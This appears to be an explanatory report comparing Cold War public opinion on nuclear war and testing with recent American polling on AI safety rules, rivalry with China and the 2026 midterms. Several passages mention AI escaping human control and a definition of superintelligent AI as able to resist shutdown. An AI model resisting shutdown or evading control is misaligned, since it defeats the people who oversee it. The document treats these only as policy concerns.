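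The United States and the Soviet Union went on to develop new weapons by testing them underground, and some of these tests leaked radioactive material. France and China had not signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980.

The treaty thus removed most of the fallout without ending the competition that had produced it, so Americans no longer had to choose between avoiding fallout and staying ahead of the Soviet Union. They also worried less about war. Boyer reports that 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did by 1965.

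## What did people accept in the nuclear arms race, and how like AI was it?

War was a greater danger of the nuclear arms race than fallout. In the early 1960s, pollsters in the United States and Britain asked people whether they would prefer nuclear war or communist rule. No published AI poll appears to have offered so direct a choice between a catastrophe and a rival's victory, so these questions are probably the closest historical match.

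### Nuclear war or communist rule

In 1961 the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany, and in August the East Germans began building the Berlin Wall. Goldberg, in a University of Colorado thesis on American opinion during the crisis, reports a Gallup poll from October 19–24. Gallup asked people to suppose they had to choose between "fighting an all-out nuclear war or living under communist rule". In response, 81% chose war and 6% chose communist rule.

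Britons were much less likely than Americans to choose war. Time describes a British Gallup poll from the Berlin crisis with the question "Would you rather be Red than dead?" In that poll, 31% chose communist rule, 21% chose nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer. Among those who chose one or the other, about 93% of Americans chose war, compared with 40% of Britons.

Some of this gap may come from the wording. One option in the American question was a fight, which a person can imagine winning, while the equivalent option in the British question was death. Time itself called the British question loaded, and may have shortened it. Still, other answers in the British poll were just as cautious. Only one person in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war, and only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving one.

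Americans were not very hopeful about surviving either. A few months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Gallup asked them about their own chances in an all-out nuclear war. Five percent said "very good", 37% said 50-50 and 52% said "poor". If people felt the same way in 1961, at least

81% + 52% − 100% = 33%

of Americans said they would choose a war that they did not expect to survive. The two polls are more than a year apart, so this is only a rough figure, but nothing in the AI surveys comes near it.

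*The Shadow Of Death*, a chapter from a book on the Cuban crisis, argues that many Americans considered nuclear war an acceptable risk in the struggle against communism, and that they often feared communism more than the bomb. The Gallup result fits this account. But the Americans who chose war were trying to avoid foreign rule at home, not to give their country a larger arsenal or a stronger economy. Polls about national advantage in AI usually concern something much closer to those gains.

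### Did they mean it?

Few Americans prepared for a nuclear attack, as people who truly expected to face this choice might have done. Gallup found in September 1961 that 7% of Americans had made plans to protect their homes from a nuclear attack. In November, after months of presidential speeches about fallout shelters, the figure was 12%. *The American Public and the Fallout-Shelter Issue* (Levine and Modell, 1964), a study for the Defense Department's civil defense office, reports that it was also 12% in early 1963. Very few of these people had built a shelter. Most had stored supplies or chosen a part of the house to hide in.

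Most people in the nine northeastern towns that Levine and Modell studied closely didn't seem to think that preparing was useless. 71% thought their neighbors would have at least an even chance of surviving an attack in fallout shelters, while 35% thought they would without shelters. The cost put some people off, and a reader of the Honolulu Star-Bulletin complained that a shelter good enough to work was expensive and hard to build.

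A simpler explanation is that most people didn't expect a war, so they could tell Gallup they would rather fight than live under communism without expecting to do either. Alsop (1962), in *The Mood of America*, interviewed more than 500 Americans shortly before the Cuban crisis and found that a large majority thought the country could avoid war. In the nine towns, only about a third thought nuclear war was probable.

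Many people also thought America could win a nuclear war. In early 1963, 71% of the townspeople believed that the country could successfully defend itself against a nuclear missile attack, a belief that Levine and Modell call overconfident. The wife of a naval officer wrote to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin in October 1961 that she preferred nuclear war to losing her freedoms. She also wanted shelters and enough surviving missiles to "insure victory". She saw the choice as one between freedom and slavery, with a war in between, and she might have answered the British question differently.

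One contributor to *The Cold War and the West* (1962) rejected both "better red than dead" and its reverse. He or she argued that people might face that extreme choice one day, but that it was pointless to make it in advance while many other options remained. The philosopher McMahan (1986) adds that a purely personal preference for being red or dead is far too narrow a basis for deciding what a country should do.

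Governments also choose policies that make nuclear war or Soviet domination more or less likely, and almost never choose directly between the two. McMahan sets out an argument for accepting a somewhat higher chance of Soviet domination in return for a lower chance of nuclear war, provided that the first risk does not rise by much more than the second falls. Even someone who would rather be dead than red might agree in a particular case. If standing firm in a crisis raised the chance of nuclear war by 10 percentage points and lowered the chance of Soviet domination by only 2, a person who thought Soviet domination three times as bad as nuclear war should still want the president to back down. Similarly, a voter who fears a Chinese lead more than an AI accident can still have reason to support strict AI rules.

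During the Berlin crisis, most Americans were willing to run some risk. In July 1961, 85% wanted to keep American troops in West Berlin even if that meant risking war. Between 62% and 70%, depending on the month, wanted the allies to try to fight their way in if the communists closed the roads and stopped planes from landing. None of these questions included an estimate of how likely the fighting was to become nuclear. A Miami Herald reader who made her own estimate, that 30 to 40 million Americans would die, wanted negotiations.

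### When war seemed near

*The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) brings together the surviving polls. The most revealing one came in September 1962, a month before the crisis, when Americans already knew that the Soviet Union was arming Cuba. Gallup asked whether sending troops to overthrow Fidel Castro would probably start an all-out war with Russia, and whether the United States should invade.

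| Expected result of sending troops | Share of all adults | Invade | Don't invade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out war likely | 51% | 19% | 69% |
| All-out war unlikely | 37% | 36% | 57% |

Multiplying the shares gives

0.51 × 19% = about 10% of all adults

who wanted to invade even though they thought all-out war with Russia was the likely result. Another 13% wanted to invade and thought such a war unlikely.

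That 10% is a better measure of accepted risk than the 81% who had chosen nuclear war a year earlier, because these people gave their own view of the danger and then said what the government should do. The stakes help explain the difference, since the alternative to war in 1961 was living under communist rule themselves, while in 1962 it was Castro staying in power in Cuba. Even then, 41% of Americans thought the Cubans would overthrow him within a few years anyway.

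Most of those who thought all-out war unlikely also opposed an invasion, so fear of war was not the only reason for restraint. Some who wanted to invade may have persuaded themselves that the Russians would not respond. If so, the table overstates how careful the public was about risk.

On October 22 President Kennedy told the nation that Soviet nuclear missiles were in Cuba and the navy would blockade the island until they were gone. He warned that nobody could foresee the losses, and spoke of a worldwide nuclear war in which even victory would be "ashes in our mouth". Within hours Gallup questioned 553 people who had heard the speech. Of these, 84% approved of the blockade and 4% disapproved.

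These people accepted a risk of nuclear war, after a clear warning, to remove a Soviet advantage close to home, but they had no estimate of how likely war was. According to *The Shadow Of Death*, Kennedy privately put the odds "between one out of three and even", and it is hard to say how many would have approved if he had said so on television. Many may also have thought the blockade safer than leaving the missiles in place or invading. They had heard only the president's side, during a crisis, when few people like to oppose a president.

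Smith disputes the usual picture of near panic during the week of the Cuban missile crisis, using a NORC survey of 547 people in two Illinois communities. Most had been thinking about the atomic bomb (65%, up from 27% that spring), but only 11.5% had changed anything they did because of Cuba, and only about 4% had done anything related to safety or survival. More people thought the crisis had reduced the chance of war (45%) than raised it (28%).

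The survey is a good record of what people did during the week, but its timing makes it slightly weaker evidence of how afraid they had been. NORC began its interviews on October 27, and the two governments reached agreement the next day, so most respondents probably already knew that the worst was over. More than half said they were less worried than when they first heard the news.

The way the Cuban missile crisis ended made the world seem safer. In September 1961, 53% of Americans expected another world war within five years, and by April 1963 only 24% did. Kennedy's approval rating rose from 61% to 74%. In 1988, 76% of registered voters thought the blockade had been right. People polled after the crisis already knew that the gamble had succeeded. If Kennedy's private estimate of the risk was anywhere near correct, a sensible person could have come out of October 1962 more frightened of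 the next crisis, but most Americans drew the opposite lesson.

### Why attention faded

In the 1950s, school air-raid drills and warning sirens made nuclear war part of ordinary life. After the test-ban treaty of 1963, most Americans stopped thinking about it much, and Boyer offers several reasons. The treaty made the danger seem smaller, although the arsenals kept growing. Tests moved underground, out of sight. Hopes for peaceful atomic energy made people think better of the atom. The theory of deterrence, which holds that neither side will attack if the other can strike back, was reassuring, and so technical that ordinary people left it to experts. Activists then turned their energy to the Vietnam War.

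Polls suggest that the treaty gets too much credit for calming people. Fear of war had already fallen steeply by April 1963, four months before the signing, so the end of the Cuban crisis probably did more. In Levine and Modell's interviews that winter, six in ten people said they had mostly had "personal things" on their minds.

Public attention to war also did not simply follow the danger people perceived. Far fewer Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem in 1965 than in 1959, but the share who expected a world war within five years rose slightly, from between 19% and 31% in 1959 to 34% in June 1965. Voters who now think AI could cause human extinction, but don't name it as an important issue, are behaving in much the same way.

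Graham also found that public awareness, knowledge and interest were about twice as high for nuclear weapons as for arms control negotiations and agreements.

### The nuclear freeze

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, and a mass movement, the nuclear freeze campaign, called for the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons under an agreement that each side could verify. According to Powell's University of Chicago thesis, expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were falling by late 1983. The best-known warnings came during that decline, when the television film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear attack on Kansas and the astronomer Carl Sagan was publicizing the theory that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter".

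In 1973 most Americans had fairly neutral feelings about the Soviet Union. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* describes how opinion worsened after the Soviet arms buildup and the invasion of Afghanistan. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* found that the public was security-conscious and that most people wanted the United States to play a more important role in the world.

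Yet Smith reports elsewhere that support for major efforts to reach nuclear agreements with the Russians rose from 58% in 1975 to 71% in 1984. Support for efforts to improve relations rose from 33% in 1973 to 60% in 1984. In the same years, Americans also increasingly wanted to get tough on communism and build up the military.

Yankelovich and Doble's article *Public mood* (1984) suggests why these attitudes could grow together. By then Americans believed that their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war. Someone who thinks this can detest the Soviet government and still want a treaty with it, since more weapons will not bring victory. This was a large change from 1963, when most of the townspeople thought the United States could defend itself against a missile attack. In the formula for when racing is worth it, the expected loss had risen and the value of a lead had fallen.

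The 71% who supported "agreements" would not necessarily all have supported a freeze on any terms. According to Graham, public support at that level normally leads the political system to act, but the two governments never adopted a freeze. They could satisfy most of the public by negotiating about something else.

A person who wants both sides to stop also has good reason to change his answer if a pollster adds that the Soviets might cheat, or that they are already ahead. A secret violation would turn a mutual freeze into a unilateral one, and a freeze that locked in a Soviet lead would take away the Americans' chance to catch up. His answer changes because the pollster has described a different agreement, not because he has become more willing to risk nuclear war.

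Britain offers the clearest example of how much a rival's weapons can affect poll answers. In 1985 the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) published a Gallup poll in which 46% of Britons opposed a defense policy "relying on the possible use of nuclear weapons". Julian Lewis, a critic of CND, doubted its interpretation of the result. In a poll for Lewis (1985), reported in *CND's Tide?*, Gallup asked whether Britain should keep nuclear weapons "as long as the Soviet Union has them". 68% were in favor and 26% were opposed. Even Labour voters favored keeping them, by 49% to 44%.

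The difference between the polls should not be attributed entirely to the mention of the Soviet Union, because the questions also covered different policies. Each side paid for the question it preferred. CND asked about relying on the possible use of the weapons, while Lewis asked about owning them. If both polls are accurate, at least 14% of Britons opposed relying on the weapons' possible use but supported owning them. Someone might want Britain to have missiles as a deterrent and still be appalled by a plan to fire them.

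### Nuclear weapons and AI compared

How far this applies to AI depends on how similar the two dangers are. In the last column of the table, "more" means the difference should make people more tolerant of AI risk than they were of nuclear risk. The entries in that column are judgments that no poll has tested.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI | Tolerance of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm visible? | Yes, from Hiroshima and the tests | Small harms are, but nobody has seen a catastrophe | More |
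| Accident or war? | Mainly war | Accident, misuse or war | Less, because a lead cannot deter an accident |
| Who builds it? | Governments and their contractors | Mostly private companies | Less, because few people trust the companies |
| Civilian benefits? | Hardly any from the weapons | Many, and people use them every day | More |
| Can anyone check that a rival complies? | Fairly well for large tests in the open, less well for tests underground | Large data centers are visible, but what runs inside them is hard to see | More, because restraint looks like a one-sided sacrifice |
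| Would a disaster reach the winner? | In an all-out war, yes | If AI escaped human control, very likely | Less if people think of extinction, otherwise little difference |

Some rows matter more than others. The visibility of the danger may matter less than expected, since most Americans had seen pictures of Hiroshima and only about one in eight took any precaution against an attack. The difference in benefits probably matters more. A hydrogen bomb gave taxpayers nothing except whatever protection it provided. An AI system may help people with their work, so they have something to lose from strict rules even if they don't care about China.

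Checking compliance may be even more important for AI than for nuclear weapons. When each side has thousands of warheads, a few hundred hidden ones change little, so an agreement can survive some cheating. If the lead in AI is only a few months, a secret six-month project could reverse it. Americans already doubt that China would keep an agreement, and with AI, that doubt could be reasonable even if the inspectors were fairly good.

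The case for the analogy is still strong. In both contests, leaders have told the public that staying ahead would keep them safe, and have given them very little idea of the odds. Americans have been willing to compete, but many would rather both sides stopped. When polled during the nuclear arms race, they chose nuclear war over communism by 81% to 6%, but the following year they opposed an invasion of Cuba by a wide margin. A poll in which most people preferred an AI catastrophe to Chinese domination would be just as poor a guide to the policies they would support.

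The first argument against the comparison with AI is that the threat people had in mind was different. Americans in 1961 were choosing between war and life under a communist government, while most AI polls ask only about China "leading", which may sound far less threatening. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much risk people would run to keep a technological lead, though it may be more relevant to those who believe that a Chinese lead would end in Chinese rule.

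Deterrence is the other large difference. An American missile could discourage a Soviet attack because it threatened the people who would have to order one. So it made some sense to think that more weapons meant more safety, even if each new weapon also slightly raised the risk of an accident. But a lead in AI cannot deter an AI accident, and someone who applies the logic of the arms race to AI will tend to overlook this and underestimate the harm racing could do.

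On balance, the nuclear polls are a better guide to how mentioning a rival will shift answers about AI than to how much risk people will accept. They may be least useful for predicting how the public would react to a near miss. In October 1962 the president said on television that the country was in danger, and nearly everyone knew that night. An AI system might come close to causing a catastrophe inside a company's data center, and the public might hear about it months later or not at all.

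## Which AI safety rules keep public support once rivalry is raised?

Required safety tests keep majority support in most polls that mention a foreign rival, and export controls are popular in large part because of the rival. A pause on more powerful AI also polls well, but pollsters have rarely asked about it alongside the argument that China would carry on. When they include that argument, only a little over half of respondents support an international agreement.

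The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, asked 1,007 likely voters about all of these policies on June 10–11, 2026. It recruited them through opt-in online panels. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the wording printed in its *AI Toplines* (2026) contradicts this. Each central question had voters choose between two of three options (safety standards, a temporary ban and no regulation) and gave no argument against either.

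| Choice | Result | Objection in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards, or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation | None |
| Safety standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% standards, 21% ban | None |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation | None |
| Required government review before release, or voluntary review | 65% required, 22% voluntary | None |
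| Formal safety review, or light-touch oversight | 68% review, 20% light touch | Red tape and slower American innovation |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% review, 19% opportunity | The need to "stay ahead of foreign competitors" |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% support, 13% oppose | Slower innovation and government control |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% support, 23% oppose | Government influence and slower American development |
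| Export controls against China, Russia and other adversaries | 64% support, 16% oppose | Harm to American companies' competitiveness |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 55% support, 26% oppose | "Adversaries like China" would continue without restrictions |

Most of the objections concern red tape or slower innovation, and only the last one mentions China. The order of the questions may also have helped the institute's side. If voters answered the questions in the printed order, they read about bioweapons, nuclear attacks and "a serious risk of losing control" of AI before choosing between standards and no regulation.

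### Tests and safety standards

Polls that don't mention a rival find very high support for safety tests. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 89% of adults wanted independent experts to review the most powerful systems before companies deployed them, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block risky ones.

The AI Policy Institute's question about foreign competitors suggests that a brief mention of rivalry does little to reduce support for safety review. In that question, 69% of voters chose safety review, compared with 68% in a similar question that mentioned only red tape. But immediately after the point about competitors, the question mentioned officials' worries about the national security risks of unreviewed models. Voters therefore heard a security argument on both sides, and no claim that a review would help China.

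Fewer than half of voters sided with regulation when Napolitan set "strict government regulations" against a possible Chinese lead. But a required test probably has an advantage over regulation in general, because voters who fear China can want the test for that reason. In its question on the testing bill, the institute included supporters' argument that tests would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology.

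Republicans are nearly as supportive as Democrats, though the institute exaggerates their support a little. It claims that more than 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure it tested, but its own figures include 62% for required review and 49% for shared international standards.

### A pause or a ban

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The institute's version would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe. It won 63% against no regulation but only 21% against safety standards, so at least

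63% − 21% = 42%

of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. They apparently wanted some restraint and took the only one on offer.

In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Since 66% preferred standards to a ban, at least 48% of voters held both opinions. The two opinions can be consistent, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, and the proposed standards included measures to stop AI from evading human control. But the statement mentioned no drawbacks, so the 82% is better evidence that Americans accept the principle than that they would support a law halting next year's models.

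Polls have found that about two-thirds of respondents favor pausing advanced AI. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of adults supported pausing work on systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. In September 2026, 68% of likely voters backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Superintelligent AI here means systems that surpass human thinking and can resist being shut down.

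An American law could not stop a Chinese developer, so the Sanders–Casar pause would be unilateral unless China chose to match it. Verasight's question did not specify which countries would pause, and some respondents may have imagined that all of them would. No published poll appears to have tested both a unilateral and a mutual AI pause on comparable groups. In the 1950s, many more Americans favored stopping nuclear tests jointly than alone. The gap for AI could be much smaller, because people have more reasons to slow AI than they had to stop testing bombs, but some gap is likely.

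The closest test of a slowdown against the rivalry argument concerns data centers. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested an argument for building more of them to boost the economy, create jobs and "stay competitive with countries like China". Respondents compared it with one of two replies. The reply that the country should build them while protecting consumers and the environment beat the argument by 44 points. The reply that it should slow or stop construction, which also attacked "tech billionaires", beat it by only 4 points. China was just one part of the case for building, so the result doesn't isolate its effect. But it suggests that people reject the case much more readily when the alternative includes both protections and data centers.

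The AI Policy Institute found a similar pattern without mentioning China. Among voters, 57% supported banning new data centers in their own communities when the alternative was data centers without AI regulation, and 38% did when the alternative included safety rules.

### Federal law and state rules

Companies that operate nationwide prefer one set of rules, or none, to fifty. Several Republican leaders have therefore tried to stop states from regulating AI, and one of their main arguments is that differing state laws would help China.

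Voters dislike the idea of barring states from regulating AI, at least when nobody gives them that argument. In the institute's poll, only 16% of respondents overall and 20% of Republicans would do so. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, another 20% would let them set their own rules, and 14% were unsure. In a 2025 YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies, people who had voted in 2024 opposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules by 55% to 18%, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*.

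However, more people want the federal government than the states to lead on regulating AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were unsure. In the same survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most voters would probably accept a federal law that replaced state rules with strong national ones. They object to removing the state rules without replacing them.

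The argument about China is also weaker against strong national rules. A single federal standard would replace the patchwork of state laws. A politician who still objected would have to argue that safety rules themselves slow the country down, and most voters side with the rules on that question.

### Export controls

Rivalry is the reason for export controls. They restrict sales of advanced chips and other AI technology to countries such as China, so it is hard to ask about them without mentioning a rival. The institute did not try to avoid mentioning one.

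Support for the controls was 64% even after voters read that they might hurt American companies and push other countries to build their own AI industries. More Republicans (72%) than Democrats (61%) supported them, the widest party gap the AI Policy Institute reports from that poll. A week later, the institute asked another 1,023 likely voters about three bills on chips. *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports 60% to 66% support for each. The bill that would require allies to match American controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China had the support of 77% of Republicans, 59% of Democrats and 50% of independents.

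The June 10–11 poll also asked which goal mattered more in AI policy. 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage", while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. Since 69% of the same voters preferred safety review to a focus on AI opportunity, at least

71% + 69% − 100% = 40%

chose both national advantage and safety review. For these people, protecting the lead means denying technology to rivals, and it does not require freeing American companies from oversight.

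Most Americans also don't want to cut China off completely. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports bipartisan support for restricting technology exports, but only 34% of Americans favor a broad reduction in trade with China, down from 57% in 2021. American Compass, a conservative think tank, found that 66% of people preferred closer economic cooperation, while 12% preferred further separation.

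### An agreement with China

Shared safety standards had the lowest support, at 55%, of any policy that the institute asked voters simply to support or oppose. Republicans favored the standards by 49% to 33%, Democrats by 55% to 28% and independents by 60% to 16%. The institute didn't ask a version of the question without the objection about China, so the poll can't show how much the objection reduced support. The difference from the 59% for national security testing could also be due to chance.

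The question was not about an agreement with China. Supporters spoke of coordinating with allies, and opponents described China as a country that would ignore the rules. Someone could reject such standards because they leave China out and still welcome a treaty that included it.

Distrust is the obvious obstacle to such a treaty. About three-quarters of voters in the 2024 New Majority survey had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep to international limits, but the survey did not cover inspections. Most Americans favored a mutual halt to nuclear tests despite distrust of the Soviet Union. A more useful survey question would describe how inspectors would check Chinese data centers and what America would do if they found cheating.

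Americans don't seem to object to international control as such. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international bodies were among the top choices for deciding how the most advanced AI should develop. Half of the voters in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll wanted America to stop every country from building powerful AI. Perhaps Americans would accept a worldwide limit more readily if America enforced it than if it depended on a promise from China, but nobody has compared the two directly.

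### The race argument in Washington

Companies have argued for years that many kinds of rules would help China get ahead. Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 California lawmakers considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The governor vetoed the bill, although that doesn't prove the warning persuaded him.

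A year later OpenAI sent the Trump administration its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, they mention China more than 30 times, and every proposal refers to it, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order.

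The rivalry argument can support opposite policies on chip sales. The Biden administration restricted them so that China could not catch up. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

Transformer argues that the idea of an AI race is largely a misreading of China. Beijing's main AI plan focuses on spreading the technology through the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The government also has not concentrated the country's computing power as a serious national attempt at AGI would require. Transformer grants that some who talk of a race have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder has paid for research groups that helped shape Biden's approach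 to China, so the article's funding does not all favor its conclusion.

Others think the threat is real. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that the side with better AI will have a decisive advantage in future wars, and that every other national security priority depends on keeping America's lead. Transformer's evidence about AGI does not refute this, because a country could gain a dangerous military advantage from AI without trying to build AGI.

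McGuire still wants the government to be able to test models before companies deploy them, and he calls the current near absence of federal regulation "politically unsustainable". He thinks export controls that widen America's lead would give it room to regulate at home. Someone who accepts this can support both controls and tests without giving up either safety or the lead, provided the controls work. If they mainly push China to build its own chips, as critics warn, that room may not last.

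The race argument has had mixed success in Congress. Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI rules warned that America would lose the arms race without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but Abiri notes that it never became law. Republicans then wanted to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill. Demand Progress (2025), which opposes the idea, summarized their case in a poll as the need to keep AI progressing for the sake of national security. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework that would override state rules while supporting some federal measures to protect children.

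### Did AI decide the midterms?

In the elections of November 3, 2026, voters made law most directly in local votes on data centers. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed having a data center in their community.

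These votes are weak evidence of public views on catastrophic risk or national advantage. A town that refuses a data center hardly affects the race with China, because the company can usually build it elsewhere. Residents can also have many reasons to refuse that are unrelated to AI escaping human control.

Democrats won control of Congress, but analysts disagree about AI's effect on the races. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key contests. The AI industry had funded super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, an American group that opposed them (not the London consultancy), called the results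 "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

But Republicans did badly in general in that election. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*, reports that voters cared most about the economy and heavily preferred Democrats on it. A Republican with the industry's support could have lost for that reason alone. The industry's money was not enough for these candidates to win, but to attribute their defeats to AI, analysts would need to show that they did worse than similar Republicans without that money.

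Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster whom Mills quotes, said that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1% of what drove people's votes. EPIC's *56% Cite AI in Vote, Yet Big Tech May Win* (2026) gives a far higher figure in its headline. The figures could both be right, since a voter may consider AI without making it the main reason for a choice.

If Buchanan's figure is right, AI could have decided only very close races. Suppose that 1% of voters choose on AI alone, that they favor the candidate who wants stricter rules by 80% to 20%, and that they would otherwise have split evenly. They add

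0.01 × (80% − 20%) = 0.6 percentage points

to that candidate's lead. A legislator who expects to win by five points can safely ignore them, even if most of the other voters would also like stricter rules.

This helps to explain why large majorities for safety tests have produced so little federal law. Companies care intensely about the rules, while most voters do not, and legislators can cite the argument about China, which some of them no doubt believe, as a patriotic reason to side with the companies. Voters who want stricter rules also have no obvious party to choose. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in September 2026, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

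Voters can give AI a low priority and still care about it. Buchanan also found that when people chose industries for the Democrats to crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Among voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 74% expect AI to become a more important political issue. McGuire predicts that it will be the most important one in the 2028 presidential election, and fears that if Congress waits for a crisis, it will hastily write rules that fail to protect Americans and damage the country's competitiveness.
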